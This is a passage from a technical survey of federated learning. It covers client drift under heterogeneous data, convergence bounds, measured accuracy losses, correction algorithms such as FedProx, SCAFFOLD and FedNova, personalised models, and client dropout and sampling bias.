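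The drawback is that a larger K reduces only the noise. The first term stays at LD²/R even if each client computes a million gradients, since the model still moves only once per round. FedAvg moves it K times, and Woodworth and colleagues asked when that advantage outweighs the drift. They measured the differences between clients by their gradients at the global optimum:

ζ*² = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇Fᵢ(w*)‖²

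They proved that once ζ* exceeds about LD/√R, there are convex problems on which FedAvg's error is at least as large as minibatch SGD's bound, for any K. To see whether ordinary problems are as bad, they again used logistic regression, this time on 25 tasks that each involved telling one even digit from one odd digit. Each of 25 clients received a mixture of its own task and all the others. FedAvg did worse than minibatch SGD unless the clients were nearly alike and K was large.

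The results for neural networks look quite different. McMahan's next-word model needed far fewer rounds with FedAvg, even though each client was a different author and the posts were not IID. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) reported in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that drift-correcting algorithms such as SCAFFOLD often perform about as well as plain FedAvg on realistic datasets, although in theory they should need far fewer rounds.

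### Drifts that cancel

Wang and colleagues argued that the standard theory measures the wrong quantity. Bounds based on ζ add up how far each client strays, regardless of direction, but the server averages the updates, so equal and opposite deviations cancel out.

In the main example, the clients have only feature skew: their inputs come from different distributions, but the same linear rule, plus random noise, produces all the labels. Because each client has few examples, the noise shifts its optimum away from the true rule, and large enough noise can make the clients' gradients differ by any amount. Even so, with one parameter and a very large number of clients, each round of K local steps multiplies the error by the average of (1 − ηaᵢ)ᴷ. More local steps make this factor smaller, so FedAvg converges to the true rule, and does so faster than gradient descent.

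The formula for the resting point explains why the feature-skew example differs from the two-client example. In the two-client example, the client with the steeper loss also had the higher optimum, so changing the weights moved the result. In the feature-skew example, the inputs determine each client's curvature, and the labelling noise determines which way its optimum shifts. Curvature and shift direction are therefore unrelated, and the shifts average out under any weights.

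Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this cancellation into account, the average drift at optimum:

ρ = ‖Σᵢ pᵢ(w* − wᵢ)‖ / (ηK)

where wᵢ is the model that client i reaches after K local steps from the global optimum w*. It is zero if one round leaves the optimum where it was. In the two-client example with K = 10, a round moves the model from 3 to 2.51, so ρ is 0.49. For losses whose curvature stays between μ and L, they proved that FedAvg with full gradients comes within a distance proportional to ρ of the optimum. On the way there, it needs up to κ times fewer rounds than gradient descent.

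They then measured ρ on two datasets with natural splits: FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, and next-word prediction on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. ρ stayed close to zero as K increased, while the usual upper bound on it grew. After 50 and 100 rounds of training on FEMNIST, the upper bound was about ten times the true value. The proof does not hold for the neural networks used in these measurements, and "the optimum" here is the model at the end of a long run of minibatch SGD. The measurements also cover only two datasets, in which the clients largely agree about the right answers. Wang and colleagues accepted that drift slows FedAvg on artificially skewed data, and suggested personalised models where ρ is very large.

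A small ρ is also not enough in general, as Patel and colleagues showed in 2024. Consider a model with two parameters, u and v, and two clients. The first client's loss depends only on u and the second's only on v. A model with the right u and v is optimal for both clients, and ρ is zero. But the first client never changes v and the second never changes u. Even if each client trains until its own parameter is optimal, averaging keeps only half of each correction, so the distance to the optimum at best halves in each round, however large K is.

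A server step size of 2 would solve this problem in one round. But Patel and colleagues also constructed problems with a shared optimum on which no combination of step sizes gets the error below order LD²/R, so even unlimited local work gives no better guarantee than gradient descent. Wang's proof does not apply to these cases because it assumes that every client's loss curves in every direction, and here the first client's loss is flat along v.

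### Differences in gradient and in curvature

The clients in that example share an optimum but have very different curvatures. This suggests measuring two kinds of heterogeneity. First-order heterogeneity is disagreement between the clients' gradients, which ζ* measures at the optimum. Second-order heterogeneity is disagreement between their curvatures. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, measured it by the smallest τ for which

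(1/N) Σᵢ ‖[∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)] − [∇Fᵢ(y) − ∇F(y)]‖² ≤ τ²‖x − y‖²

holds for every pair of models x and y. The brackets contain the gap between a client's gradient and the overall gradient, and τ limits how fast that gap can change as the model moves. For the original two-client example, with curvatures 1 and 3, τ = 1 and ζ* = 3. If both curvatures were 2, with the same optima, ζ* would rise to 4 while τ fell to 0, and the bias would disappear.

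Earlier proofs in favour of local steps assumed that the gradient gap is bounded at every possible w. This assumption is very restrictive. In the two-client example, the first client's gap is 6 − w, which is unbounded. For quadratic losses, the gap is bounded everywhere only if all clients have identical curvature, so the assumption excludes the differences in curvature that cause the bias.

Patel and colleagues' 2026 proof avoids it by following the gap only along the path that training takes. The gap there is at most about ζ* plus τ times the distance from the optimum. That gap limits how far the clients can spread apart in a round, and the spread in turn limits how far the average model can stray from the optimum. With a small enough step size, the argument closes on itself. For convex losses, full participation, a server step size of 1 and no gradient noise, the resulting error is at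 most of order

LD²/(KR) + (Lτ²)^(1/3) D²/R^(2/3) + (Lζ*²D⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3)

and there are problems on which it is at least of order

LD²/(KR) + min{LD²/R, τD²/√R} + min{LD², ζ*²/L, (Lζ*²D⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3)}

The first term is the same in both expressions and shrinks as either K or R grows, so local work reduces it. The other terms come from differing curvatures and differing gradients, and more local work does not reduce them. The terms in τ do not quite match. A second upper bound, in which τD²/√R and ζ*D/√R replace the last two terms, closes much of the gap. Together with an older upper bound, these results settle FedAvg's worst case for most combinations of τ and ζ*, but one region remains unresolved.

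In the noise-free case, FedAvg has a better guarantee than minibatch SGD when K is large and

τ ≲ L/√R and ζ* ≲ LD/√R

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Over 100 rounds, the clients' curvatures may differ by roughly a tenth of the maximum curvature L, and over 10,000 rounds by only a hundredth. FedAvg's guaranteed advantage is therefore greatest when rounds are few and a moderately accurate model is good enough. As the number of rounds grows, minibatch SGD catches up, because it has no drift to overcome.

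When losses are not quadratic, some bias can remain even if the clients' curvature functions are equal. One construction in the 2026 proof uses a loss with curvature L/2 to the left of zero and L to the right, then adds an upward slope for one client and a downward slope for the other. The difference between the clients' gradients is the same everywhere, so τ = 0. But with L = 2 and slopes of +2 and −2, the clients' optima are −2 and 1, which average to −0.5, while the global optimum is 0. The bias arises because the two clients' optima lie in regions with different curvature.

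All these bounds apply to convex losses, so for neural networks they indicate what to look for but do not predict accuracy. The drop in accuracy in practice has to be measured by experiment.

### Measured losses of accuracy

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the problem with early measurements in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. They divided three datasets among ten clients and compared FedAvg with SGD on the pooled data. With two classes per client, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and by 12 to 16 points on CIFAR-10 and a set of spoken keywords. With one class per client, it fell by as much as 11 points on MNIST, 51 on CIFAR-10 and 55 on the keywords. Training for five local epochs instead of one made almost no difference to these drops.

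To explain the drop, they computed the weight divergence, ‖w_FedAvg − w_SGD‖ / ‖w_SGD‖, for two runs that started from the same parameters. It grew with the skew of the labels, which they measured for each client by

Σ_c |Pᵢ(y = c) − P(y = c)|

They called this sum the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, it runs from 0 for a client with the overall mix of classes to 1.8 for a client with a single class. They proved an upper limit on the weight divergence that adds the divergence left over from earlier rounds, which local training can amplify, to a new contribution proportional to this distance. Divergence is only a rough guide to accuracy, because networks that differ only in the order of their units can have very different weights and identical predictions.

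Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 81.0% at a distance of 0 to 80.2% at 0.72, but then to 73.8% at 1.44, 54.4% at 1.764 and 44.0% at 1.8. At a distance of 1.764, 98.2% of a client's images belong to one class, and at 1.8 all of them do. Having just 1.8% of images from other classes thus raised accuracy by 10.4 points. Single-class clients are an extreme case, and results for them are a poor guide to results for even slightly mixed data.

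*FedXCrop* (2026), a controlled comparison, found much smaller losses when it trained a crop disease classifier in several ways and averaged the results over repeated runs. Centralised training reached about 99.4% accuracy, FedAvg on IID data 98.8%, and FedAvg on Dirichlet splits 98.8% at α = 1, 98.6% at α = 0.5 and 97.8% at α = 0.1. Of the 1.6 points lost at α = 0.1, about 0.6 came from federated training itself, since accuracy fell by that much even with IID data, and the other 1.0 came from the skew. In a statistical test on one set of runs, only the α = 0.1 split gave results detectably different from those on IID data. Recall, the share of each disease's images that the model recognised, fell more than precision, which suggests that the model had begun to miss some diseases.

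Performance drops far more on other tasks. In *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026), a classifier of three-dimensional shapes reached 92.3% with centralised training and 58.5% with FedAvg on five label-skewed clients. Training lasted only 20 rounds, so part of that gap may reflect slow progress rather than a worse final model. *FedReason* (2026) reports 87.3% for FedAvg on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 and 65.7% at α = 0.1. Results at α = 0.1 also varied by almost 5 points between runs. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026), label skews that clearly hurt performance on CIFAR-10 barely affected it on MNIST, except when each client had a single label. Results on MNIST alone therefore tend to make FedAvg look more tolerant of skew than it is.

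*Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of model over a wide range of α. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| α | GRU, news articles | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Large vision transformer, ImageNet | DeepSeek-R1-32B, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 77.7 | 60.5 |
| 0.01 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
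| 0.1 | 74.7 | 54.2 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 75.2 | 57.4 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 74.8 | 57.0 | 80.7 | 82.9 |

The GRU is a small text network, and GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The models lost at most about 5 points when α fell from 10 to 0.1, and two of them lost less than half a point. The large drops came at values of α well below those in most experiments. Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points. The 32-billion-parameter language model lost 22 points over the full range, and the vision transformer lost 3.

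Lei and colleagues attribute the losses to the distance between the clients' optima, which they argue prevents any single model from fitting all the data perfectly. Across the five values of α, that distance correlated strongly with accuracy for every model. But for ResNet-18 the distance rose from 0.97 at α = 0.1 to 1.10 at α = 10 while accuracy improved, so distance cannot fully explain the losses. Their lower limit on the loss also applies only near the optima the clients have found, and a better shared model may exist elsewhere. Centralised training on the pooled crop images found such a model, which FedAvg had not reached.

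## Algorithms that correct for differing local data

Training on pooled data can produce a model that FedAvg misses, so researchers have tried to correct the averaging by changing how long the clients train, what loss they minimise, which gradients they follow and how the server uses the results. Some have given up on a single shared model. These changes are easy to compare on the two-client example, with losses F₁(w) = ½w² and F₂(w) = (3/2)(w − 4)². The best shared model there is w = 3, and FedAvg with K = 10 local steps and η = 0.1 settles at 2.39.

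### Less local training as the rounds go by

One remedy that needs no new algorithm is to reduce K, the number of local steps per round, as training proceeds. In the example, ten local steps per round bring the model close to 2.39 within a few rounds. Single steps then carry it on to 3, because averaging after one step has no bias. Mills, Hu and Min (2023), in *Faster Federated Learning with Decaying Number of Local SGD Steps*, worked out schedules for reducing K. Shrinking the step size also limits drift, but reducing K shortens each round too, because clients carry out fewer steps. On four datasets, including Shakespeare, the schedules could match or beat a shrinking step size in training time, computation and accuracy.

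*Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) presents FedStop, an algorithm in which each client chooses its own number of epochs. A client trains for another epoch only if the predicted drop in its loss exceeds a set multiple of the predicted growth in its squared distance from the global model. Between the first 100 and last 100 of 1,000 rounds, the average number of epochs fell from 3.8 to 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to 4.7 on FEMNIST. Shuffling the epoch counts among the clients in each round did not detectably change accuracy, so the stage of training seems to matter more than which client trains for longer.

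### A penalty for leaving the global model

FedProx, which *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced, changes the loss that each client minimises. Client i minimises

Fᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

where wₜ is the global model it received and λ is the weight of the penalty. A local step becomes

w ← w − η[∇Fᵢ(w) + λ(w − wₜ)]

so the pull back towards wₜ grows as the client moves away. The server averages the results as before, and λ = 0 gives FedAvg. The messages stay the same size, and the only real cost is another setting to tune.

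Suppose that each client in the example solves its local problem exactly. A client with curvature aᵢ then covers a fraction sᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + λ) of the distance to its own optimum. Putting these fractions into the earlier formula for the resting point, 4s₂/(s₁ + s₂), gives

w = 3 − 3/(3 + 2λ)

FedProx therefore settles at 2.4 for λ = 1 and at about 2.87 for λ = 10. A heavier penalty reduces the bias but never removes it, and slows training. Each round removes 63% of the remaining distance to the resting point for λ = 1, but only 16% for λ = 10. FedAvg with ten steps of η = 0.01 is slightly less biased and slightly faster than FedProx with λ = 10, settling at 2.93 and removing 18% per round.

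Karimireddy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing convergence proofs. When gradients are exact and clients' optima are very similar, FedProx and FedAvg need the same number of rounds up to a constant factor, so FedProx's penalty brings no theoretical advantage.

The practical case for FedProx is better. The 2018 paper reports more stable convergence than FedAvg on heterogeneous data, and the server can accept unfinished work from slow clients. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of medical tasks that combine several types of data, compared six algorithms in 16 settings. FedProx came first in seven and did particularly well on non-IID data. The penalty makes little difference when FedAvg already works well. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025), FedProx and FedAvg were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on CIFAR-10 at every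 level of feature noise.

### Correcting the local gradients

SCAFFOLD, the algorithm by Karimireddy and colleagues, can remove the bias entirely in the two-client example. Each client stores a vector cᵢ, which estimates its own gradient, and the server stores the average of these vectors, c. A local step is

w ← w − η[gᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c]

where gᵢ(w) is the gradient on the current batch. Subtracting cᵢ cancels the client's pull towards its own optimum, and adding c substitutes the average pull of all the clients. After K steps, the client sets

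cᵢ ← cᵢ − c + (wₜ − wᵢ)/(Kη)

which equals the average of the gradients it computed during the round. It then sends the server its model update and the change in cᵢ.

At w = 3, the two clients' gradients are 3 and −3, and their average is 0. With c₁ = 3, c₂ = −3 and c = 0, each client's corrected gradient is zero. Neither client moves, however many steps it takes, so the model stays at the true optimum.

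The clients do not have these values at the start. If all the corrections begin at zero, the first round is the same as in FedAvg and moves the model from 3 to 2.51. The next four rounds move it to 2.66, 2.82, 2.92 and 2.96, while c₁ and c₂ approach 3 and −3. FedAvg would have continued down to 2.39.

The convergence guarantee improves accordingly. If the losses curve upwards in every direction and the gradients are exact, SCAFFOLD needs only a fixed number of extra rounds to make its error 100 times smaller, however unlike the data are, and not the tenfold increase that FedAvg may need. For quadratic losses with every client present, the number of rounds is of order

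L/(μK) + δ/μ

apart from logarithmic factors, where δ is the largest gap between one client's curvature and the average. More local steps shrink only the first term, so they help most when the clients' curvatures are similar.

SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic, because the server sends both w and c, and each client returns two vectors of the same size. With the MNIST network from the 2017 experiments, traffic rises from 6.7 to 13.3 megabytes in each direction. Each client must also keep cᵢ between rounds. Ten hospitals that take part in every round can do this easily, but phones cannot. The phones that trained the Japanese Gboard model took part about 2.3 times on average in 38 days, so their stored estimates would usually have been long out of date.

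Outdated estimates can do harm even when all clients have identical losses. Such clients need no correction, but estimates from different rounds differ, so the correction c − cᵢ is not zero. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) proves that if only some clients take part in each round, an error of order LD²/R is unavoidable in the worst case, even with identical clients and exact gradients. Extra local steps do not remove this error.

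In *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed SCAFFOLD with noisy gradients by treating the model and all the corrections as one random process. For losses that curve upwards in every direction, and small enough steps, they proved that this process settles into a steady pattern of fluctuation. They also proved that the number of gradients each client must compute is inversely proportional to the number of clients, up to a limit. Sharing the computation is one of the main reasons to train together, but earlier analyses had proved this benefit only for quadratic losses or with a separate server step size. According to Mangold and colleagues, using a separate server step size essentially turns SCAFFOLD into minibatch SGD.

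They also found a small bias that does not shrink as more clients join. Noise keeps the local models moving around, and unless the loss is quadratic, the average gradient over their positions differs from the gradient at their average position. SCAFFOLD corrects for differences between clients, but not for this bias.

### Why SCAFFOLD often disappoints on neural networks

Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, offer an explanation based on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. SCAFFOLD works only if the gradients from the last round are still roughly right in the current one. Gradients change quickly where curvature is sharp, so the convergence proof requires the sharpness to stay below order 1/(ηK), where η is the step size and K is the number of local steps per round. But when neural networks train,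 sharpness tends to rise until it levels off at a value that depends on the step size. In one SCAFFOLD run with η = 0.005 and K = 32, it levelled off at about 1,250, while 1/(ηK) is about 6. Raising K lowers the limit but had almost no effect on the sharpness.

The comparison of FedAvg and SCAFFOLD used eight clients with strongly skewed labels and the best of three step sizes for each algorithm. On CIFAR-10, where sharpness stayed high, FedAvg reached a lower training loss in all six combinations of network depth and dataset size, for example 0.70 against 0.83. On MNIST, where sharpness fell, SCAFFOLD reached a lower loss in all six, for example 0.0067 against 0.0642.

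On CIFAR-10, the error in SCAFFOLD's estimate of the overall gradient also correlated with the sharpness, at between 0.54 and 0.81. For FedAvg, the correlations were between −0.16 and 0.16. Correlations cannot prove the mechanism, and the two datasets differ in many other ways. But SCAFFOLD did well on MNIST with networks of up to seven layers, which is evidence against the earlier view that non-convex losses are enough to make it fail.

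Other experiments produced conflicting results even on the same dataset. Xiao and colleagues ran SCAFFOLD without tuning it, and it collapsed in all five runs on CIFAR-10 and in four of five on FEMNIST. On Shakespeare it averaged 54.9%, the best result of any method they tested. In *FedOAED* (2025), SCAFFOLD got stuck near 20% on Shakespeare. Both experiments used only some of the clients in each round, so other settings probably explain the difference.

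### Corrections at the server

In FedAvg, clients with more data have too much influence because they also take more local steps. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) introduced FedNova, which divides each update by the client's number of steps, Kᵢ, before averaging:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + K̄ Σᵢ (mᵢ/mₜ) Δᵢ/Kᵢ

where K̄ = Σᵢ (mᵢ/mₜ) Kᵢ is the weighted average number of steps. If every client takes the same number of steps, this is just FedAvg, so FedNova does nothing about the difference in curvature in the main example.

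FedNova does help in the variant with equal curvatures, where the second client has three times as much data. When the clients take one and three steps with η = 0.1, FedAvg settles at 3.56 and FedNova at 2.92, much closer to the optimum of 3. But with ten and thirty steps, FedAvg settles at 3.26 and FedNova at 2.38, which is farther from the optimum. The second client is almost at its own optimum after thirty steps, so its last steps are tiny, and dividing its update by 30 gives it too little influence. FedNova works best when each client covers only a small part of the distance to its own optimum in a round.

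The server can also change what it does with the average update, Δ̄. FedAvg simply adds it to the model. But −Δ̄ resembles a gradient, and researchers call it a pseudo-gradient, so the server can feed it into any standard optimiser:

- A server step size multiplies the update: w ← w + ηₛΔ̄.
- Momentum adds up past updates, v ← βv + Δ̄, and the server then sets w ← w + ηₛv. The model moves faster in directions on which successive rounds agree.
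- Adaptive optimisers give each parameter its own step size, which is smaller where recent updates have been large. FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi, three of the methods that *FedAdaVR* (2026) uses for comparison, are of this kind.

These methods need no extra communication or work from the clients. But none of them changes the fixed point, because the average update there is zero.

A larger server step size helps indirectly, by making small local steps fast enough to be practical. In the two-client example with η = 0.01, a server step size of 5 removes 90% of the remaining distance per round instead of 18%. This converges faster than FedAvg with η = 0.1 and settles closer to the optimum. With millions of parameters, the server step size is harder to choose, because one that suits directions of low curvature can be too large for directions of higher curvature.

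### The same scheme in language-model training

DiLoCo, the low-communication method for training large language models, also has local steps and a server step. Each worker, usually a group of processors, takes K steps with AdamW, a common adaptive optimiser. The workers' average update then goes into an outer optimiser with Nesterov momentum. In the notation used here, the outer step that *AutoLoCo* (2026) gives is

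v ← βv + Δ̄, then w ← w + ηₛ(Δ̄ + βv)

Nesterov momentum gives the newest update more weight than ordinary momentum does. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026) reports that it worked better than plain SGD or Adam as the outer optimiser in the original DiLoCo experiments of 2023. Differing local data is easier to handle in DiLoCo than on phones, because a single operator usually runs all the workers and can shuffle the data among them. The aim is therefore mainly to save communication.

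Research in 2026 has concentrated on when workers communicate and with whom. AutoLoCo adjusts the number of local steps during training. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), each worker exchanges information with a few peers rather than with all the others. Nesterov momentum again gave the best results, with up to 32 workers. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the time workers spend waiting for one another. Averaging the workers' momentum as well as their models unexpectedly made training less stable, with large spikes in the loss.

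The outer settings still need a lot of tuning. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* used eight workers, 30 local steps and models of 178 million to 1 billion parameters. At the smallest size, it tried momentum values from 0.6 to 0.9 and server step sizes from 0.5 to 2. *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) found that clearing the stored momentum at intervals makes training less sensitive to these choices. It also cites evidence that the scheme has some benefits with a single worker, which must come from the outer step itself because there is nothing to average.

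### Comparisons with tuned FedAvg

A new algorithm can easily look better than FedAvg if its designers tune only their own method or test on a single split. *FedGPS* (2025) ran FedAvg on five random splits of CIFAR-10 with the same Dirichlet setting, α = 0.1, and its accuracy ranged from 39% to 58%, a difference larger than many published improvements.

Xiao and colleagues were more careful than most, choosing each method's settings on five random seeds and reporting results on five others. Every method used the same data splits and client samples. All the methods shared one step size per dataset, and FedNova used the number of epochs that worked best for FedAvg. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round. The table gives the average percentage accuracy and, after the slash, the accuracy for the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy.

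| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | FEMNIST | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, tuned epochs | 60.2 / 30.7 | 81.8 / 68.3 | 50.0 / 49.4 |
| FedProx | 51.6 / 26.8 | 82.0 / 68.2 | 50.7 / 49.2 |
| FedNova | 63.1 / 34.8 | 82.1 / 71.6 | 50.1 / 50.4 |
| FedStop | 63.5 / 39.0 | 81.1 / 73.1 | 50.1 / 49.5 |

On the two natural splits, FEMNIST and Shakespeare, tuned FedAvg was within a point of all three alternatives in average accuracy. It was also within a point of FedNova and FedStop on CIFAR-100 and on a milder split of CIFAR-10. The main exception among the tuned methods was FedProx on the strongly skewed CIFAR-10 split, where one of its five runs collapsed and lowered its average.

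The differences were larger for the worst-served clients, so average accuracy alone would have hidden most of the benefit of these corrections. FedStop raised these clients' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 points over tuned FedAvg, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 11. FedNova could match FedStop for these clients only by running at least twice as many local epochs, and its average accuracy was then slightly lower.

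*Debunking Optimization Myths in Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared FedAvg with five newer methods on two medical tasks, with the images divided among 100 clients at α = 0.1. On images of bowel tissue, FedAvg reached 93.9% and the best method 94.8%. On blood cells, FedAvg reached 92.7%, while FedDyn, FedSpeed and FedSMOO all reached about 97%. These three combine a penalty like FedProx's with a stored correction like SCAFFOLD's. The gap of more than 4 points on blood cells seems too large to fit the paper's conclusion that the choice of method has only a limited effect.

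Their evidence that other settings matter more is convincing. In a separate test on blood cells, those three methods were about 14 points ahead of FedAvg with one local epoch, but at most 0.1 points ahead with 20. Raising the local step size from 0.001 to 0.01 cut FedSMOO's accuracy on bowel tissue to 19%. Changing the clients' optimiser from SGD to RMSProp, a common adaptive method, cut FedAvg's accuracy from over 93% to as low as 20%. An engineer with only a few training runs should probably use them to tune the step size and the number of local epochs before trying a new algorithm.

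### Giving up the single model

Even a perfect correction leads only to the best shared model, which may fit some clients' data poorly. At w = 3, the first client in the example has a loss of 4.5 and the second has a loss of 1.5, although each could reach zero by training alone. Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model while sharing some of the training.

FedProx already produces a personalized model for each client during training. With λ = 1, the global model settles at 2.4, and local training takes the two clients to 1.2 and 3.6. If the clients keep these models instead of using the average, their losses are 0.72 and 0.24, for an average of 0.48, compared with 3 for the best shared model. Clients can also share most of a network's layers and each have their own final layer, or fine-tune the finished global model on their own data.

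A client with little data may still be better off with the shared model. Suppose that N clients each estimate a single number from mᵢ noisy measurements, with the same mᵢ for everyone, and that each measurement has variance σ². A client's own estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/mᵢ. Averaging all the estimates cuts the noise to σ²/(Nmᵢ), but adds d², the squared distance between this client's true value and the average true value. The shared estimate is therefore better when

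d² < (σ²/mᵢ)(1 − 1/N)

With ten hospitals, σ = 10 and 100 measurements each, sharing helps a hospital only if its true value is within 0.95 of the average. With 10,000 measurements each, that limit falls to 0.095. The results from the Brazilian hospitals fit this pattern.

Clustering is a compromise between one shared model and a separate model for each client. It trains one model for each group of similar clients, such as keyboard users who write in the same dialect. In one common scheme, the server sends out several models, and each client trains the one with the lowest loss on its own data. The server then averages the updates for each model separately. The scheme makes downloads larger, leaves less data to train each model, and requires someone to choose the number of groups.

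Personalised models can score far higher than a global one. *FedRE* (2025) reports that LG-FedAvg, which shares only part of each network, reached 86.9% on CIFAR-10, while FedAvg reached 55.2%. Part of the gap arises because a personalised model needs to do well only on its own client's mix of classes, which is easier when that client has few classes. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on data from all clients.

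Personalisation is most useful under concept shift, when the same input calls for different answers at different clients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Aggregation* that even partial sharing is unlikely to help if the clients' data differ too drastically. They propose using the differences to direct new patients to the most suitable hospital. Their network has one output for the diagnosis and another that predicts which hospital an example came from. The second output has extreme label skew, because every example at a hospital has that hospital as its label. It drifts so much in local training that they give it less weight in the loss.

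A personalised model also needs local data, so a hospital with few records that has just joined the network has to start with the shared model.

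## Clients that drop out, arrive late or take part unevenly

A federated model, shared or personalised, can only learn from clients whose updates reach the server. Crashes, lost connections and slow phones delay training even when no client is malicious. If the missing clients' data differ from everyone else's, the model also becomes biased towards the clients that do take part.

### Why the server does not wait

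If each of 100 phones independently has a 6% chance of dropping out during a round, the chance that all of them finish is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500. A server that waited for every phone would hardly ever complete a round. Even without dropouts, each round would last as long as its slowest client, or straggler, took. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system for training on phones, where training times for one language model varied by a factor of more than 100. When the server waited for all 1,000 clients in a round, the average round took 21 times as long as the average client.

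Servers usually handle this by over-selection, which means inviting more clients than they need, closing the round when enough have reported or a deadline passes, and ignoring the rest. Google's 2019 system, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, typically invited 130% of the target number. On average, 6% to 10% of the phones dropped out. For a target of 100 updates, 130 invitations would leave 117 to 122 working phones, so the server could ignore the slowest 17 to 22. If too few phones reported in time, the server abandoned the round. In the logs for one group of phones, the server accepted the results of 75% of training sessions and rejected 22% because they arrived too late, while another 2% of sessions stopped before finishing.

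More than a fifth of those sessions were wasted, and over-selection can also bias the model. Huba and colleagues trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones in three ways. The table gives the perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, after a million client updates. Lower is better. The last row is a method without rounds, explained below.

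| Method | All clients | Clients with the most data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every client | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Over-selection | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
| Buffered asynchronous training | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

Over-selection made training seven times faster, but it raised perplexity by 53% for the clients with the most data (the 99th percentile). A phone with more text takes more steps per epoch, so it often finishes last and the server discards its update. These clients got much better predictions than the average client when the server waited for everyone, but they lost that advantage entirely with over-selection.

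### Sampling clients without bias

The server also leaves clients out deliberately by picking only n of the N clients for each round. Random picking does no lasting harm if the server weights clients correctly, but FedAvg usually weights each client by its share of the data in that round, which introduces some bias. Suppose two clients hold 75% and 25% of the data, and the server picks one of them per round with equal probability. The chosen client gets a weight of 1 because it holds all of that round's data, so over many rounds the two clients count equally. The bias shrinks as the server picks more clients per round.

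Li and colleagues analysed two schemes that can keep the average unbiased:

- Draw n clients with probabilities equal to their data shares, pᵢ, allowing repeats, and give every draw the same weight, 1/n.
- Draw n different clients, all equally likely, and give each a weight of pᵢN/n.

In the example, the first scheme picks the larger client 75% of the time. The second picks each client half of the time and weights them by 1.5 and 0.5, so their average contributions are 0.75 and 0.25. The weights in a single round need not add up to 1, so applying them to whole models would rescale the models. The server should apply them to updates instead.

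Sampling also adds noise. In the convergence bound given earlier, it adds

4K²G²/n

to the constant C, where G limits the size of the gradients. For the second scheme, with equal amounts of data, this term shrinks by a factor of (N − n)/(N − 1), which is zero when everyone takes part. The term is small compared with the drift term already in C. With K = 10, drift contributes 648G², while sampling adds at most 40G² with 10 clients per round and 4G² with 100. Li and colleagues concluded that a server can sample a small share of the clients without slowing convergence much. By the same arithmetic, their bound gives a server little reason to sample more clients.

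Later analyses found a larger benefit. Yang, Fang and Liu (2021), in *Achieving Linear Speedup with Partial Worker Participation in Non-IID Federated Learning*, dropped the limit G and allowed non-convex losses. For such losses, a proof can usually guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, not that the model is the best one. With a separate server step size, they showed that the squared gradient after R rounds is at most of order

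√K/√(nR) + 1/R

Once R is large, the first term dominates, and doubling the number of clients per round halves the number of rounds needed. But that term grows with K, so more local steps appear to worsen the effect of sampling clients. The proof also relies on the restrictive assumption, discussed earlier, that the gap between each client's gradient and the overall gradient has a fixed limit.

More recently, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition*, removed both the limit on gradient differences and the factor of √K. They also let the noise in a client's gradients grow as its loss rises above its minimum, where earlier proofs had assumed a fixed limit. The leading terms of their bound have the form

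A/√(nKR) + B√((N − n)/((N − 1)nR))

where A and B depend on the starting loss, the curvature and Γ, the average cost to the clients of sharing one model. A also depends on the noise. More local steps reduce the first term and leave the second, which comes from sampling, unchanged. Sampling still has a price. In simulations with 40 clients and a fixed step size, the final loss was 14 to 34 times as far above its minimum with four clients per round as with all 40.

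### When absence depends on the data

These proofs assume that the server picks clients at random and that the chosen clients report. Real absences are often linked to the data. Suppose that two equally large groups of clients have losses with the same curvature and optima at 0 and 4, so the best shared model is w = 2. One update arrives per round, and it comes from the first group three times as often as from the second. If each client covers a fraction s of the distance to its own optimum, the average change in a round is

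0.75·s(0 − w) + 0.25·s(4 − w) = s(1 − w)

The model therefore settles around 1 instead of 2. If it moves only ¼ of the distance at a time, or averages over more clients per round, it fluctuates less but still settles around 1. With losses of ½w² and ½(w − 4)² for the two groups, the second group's loss rises from 2 to 4.5.

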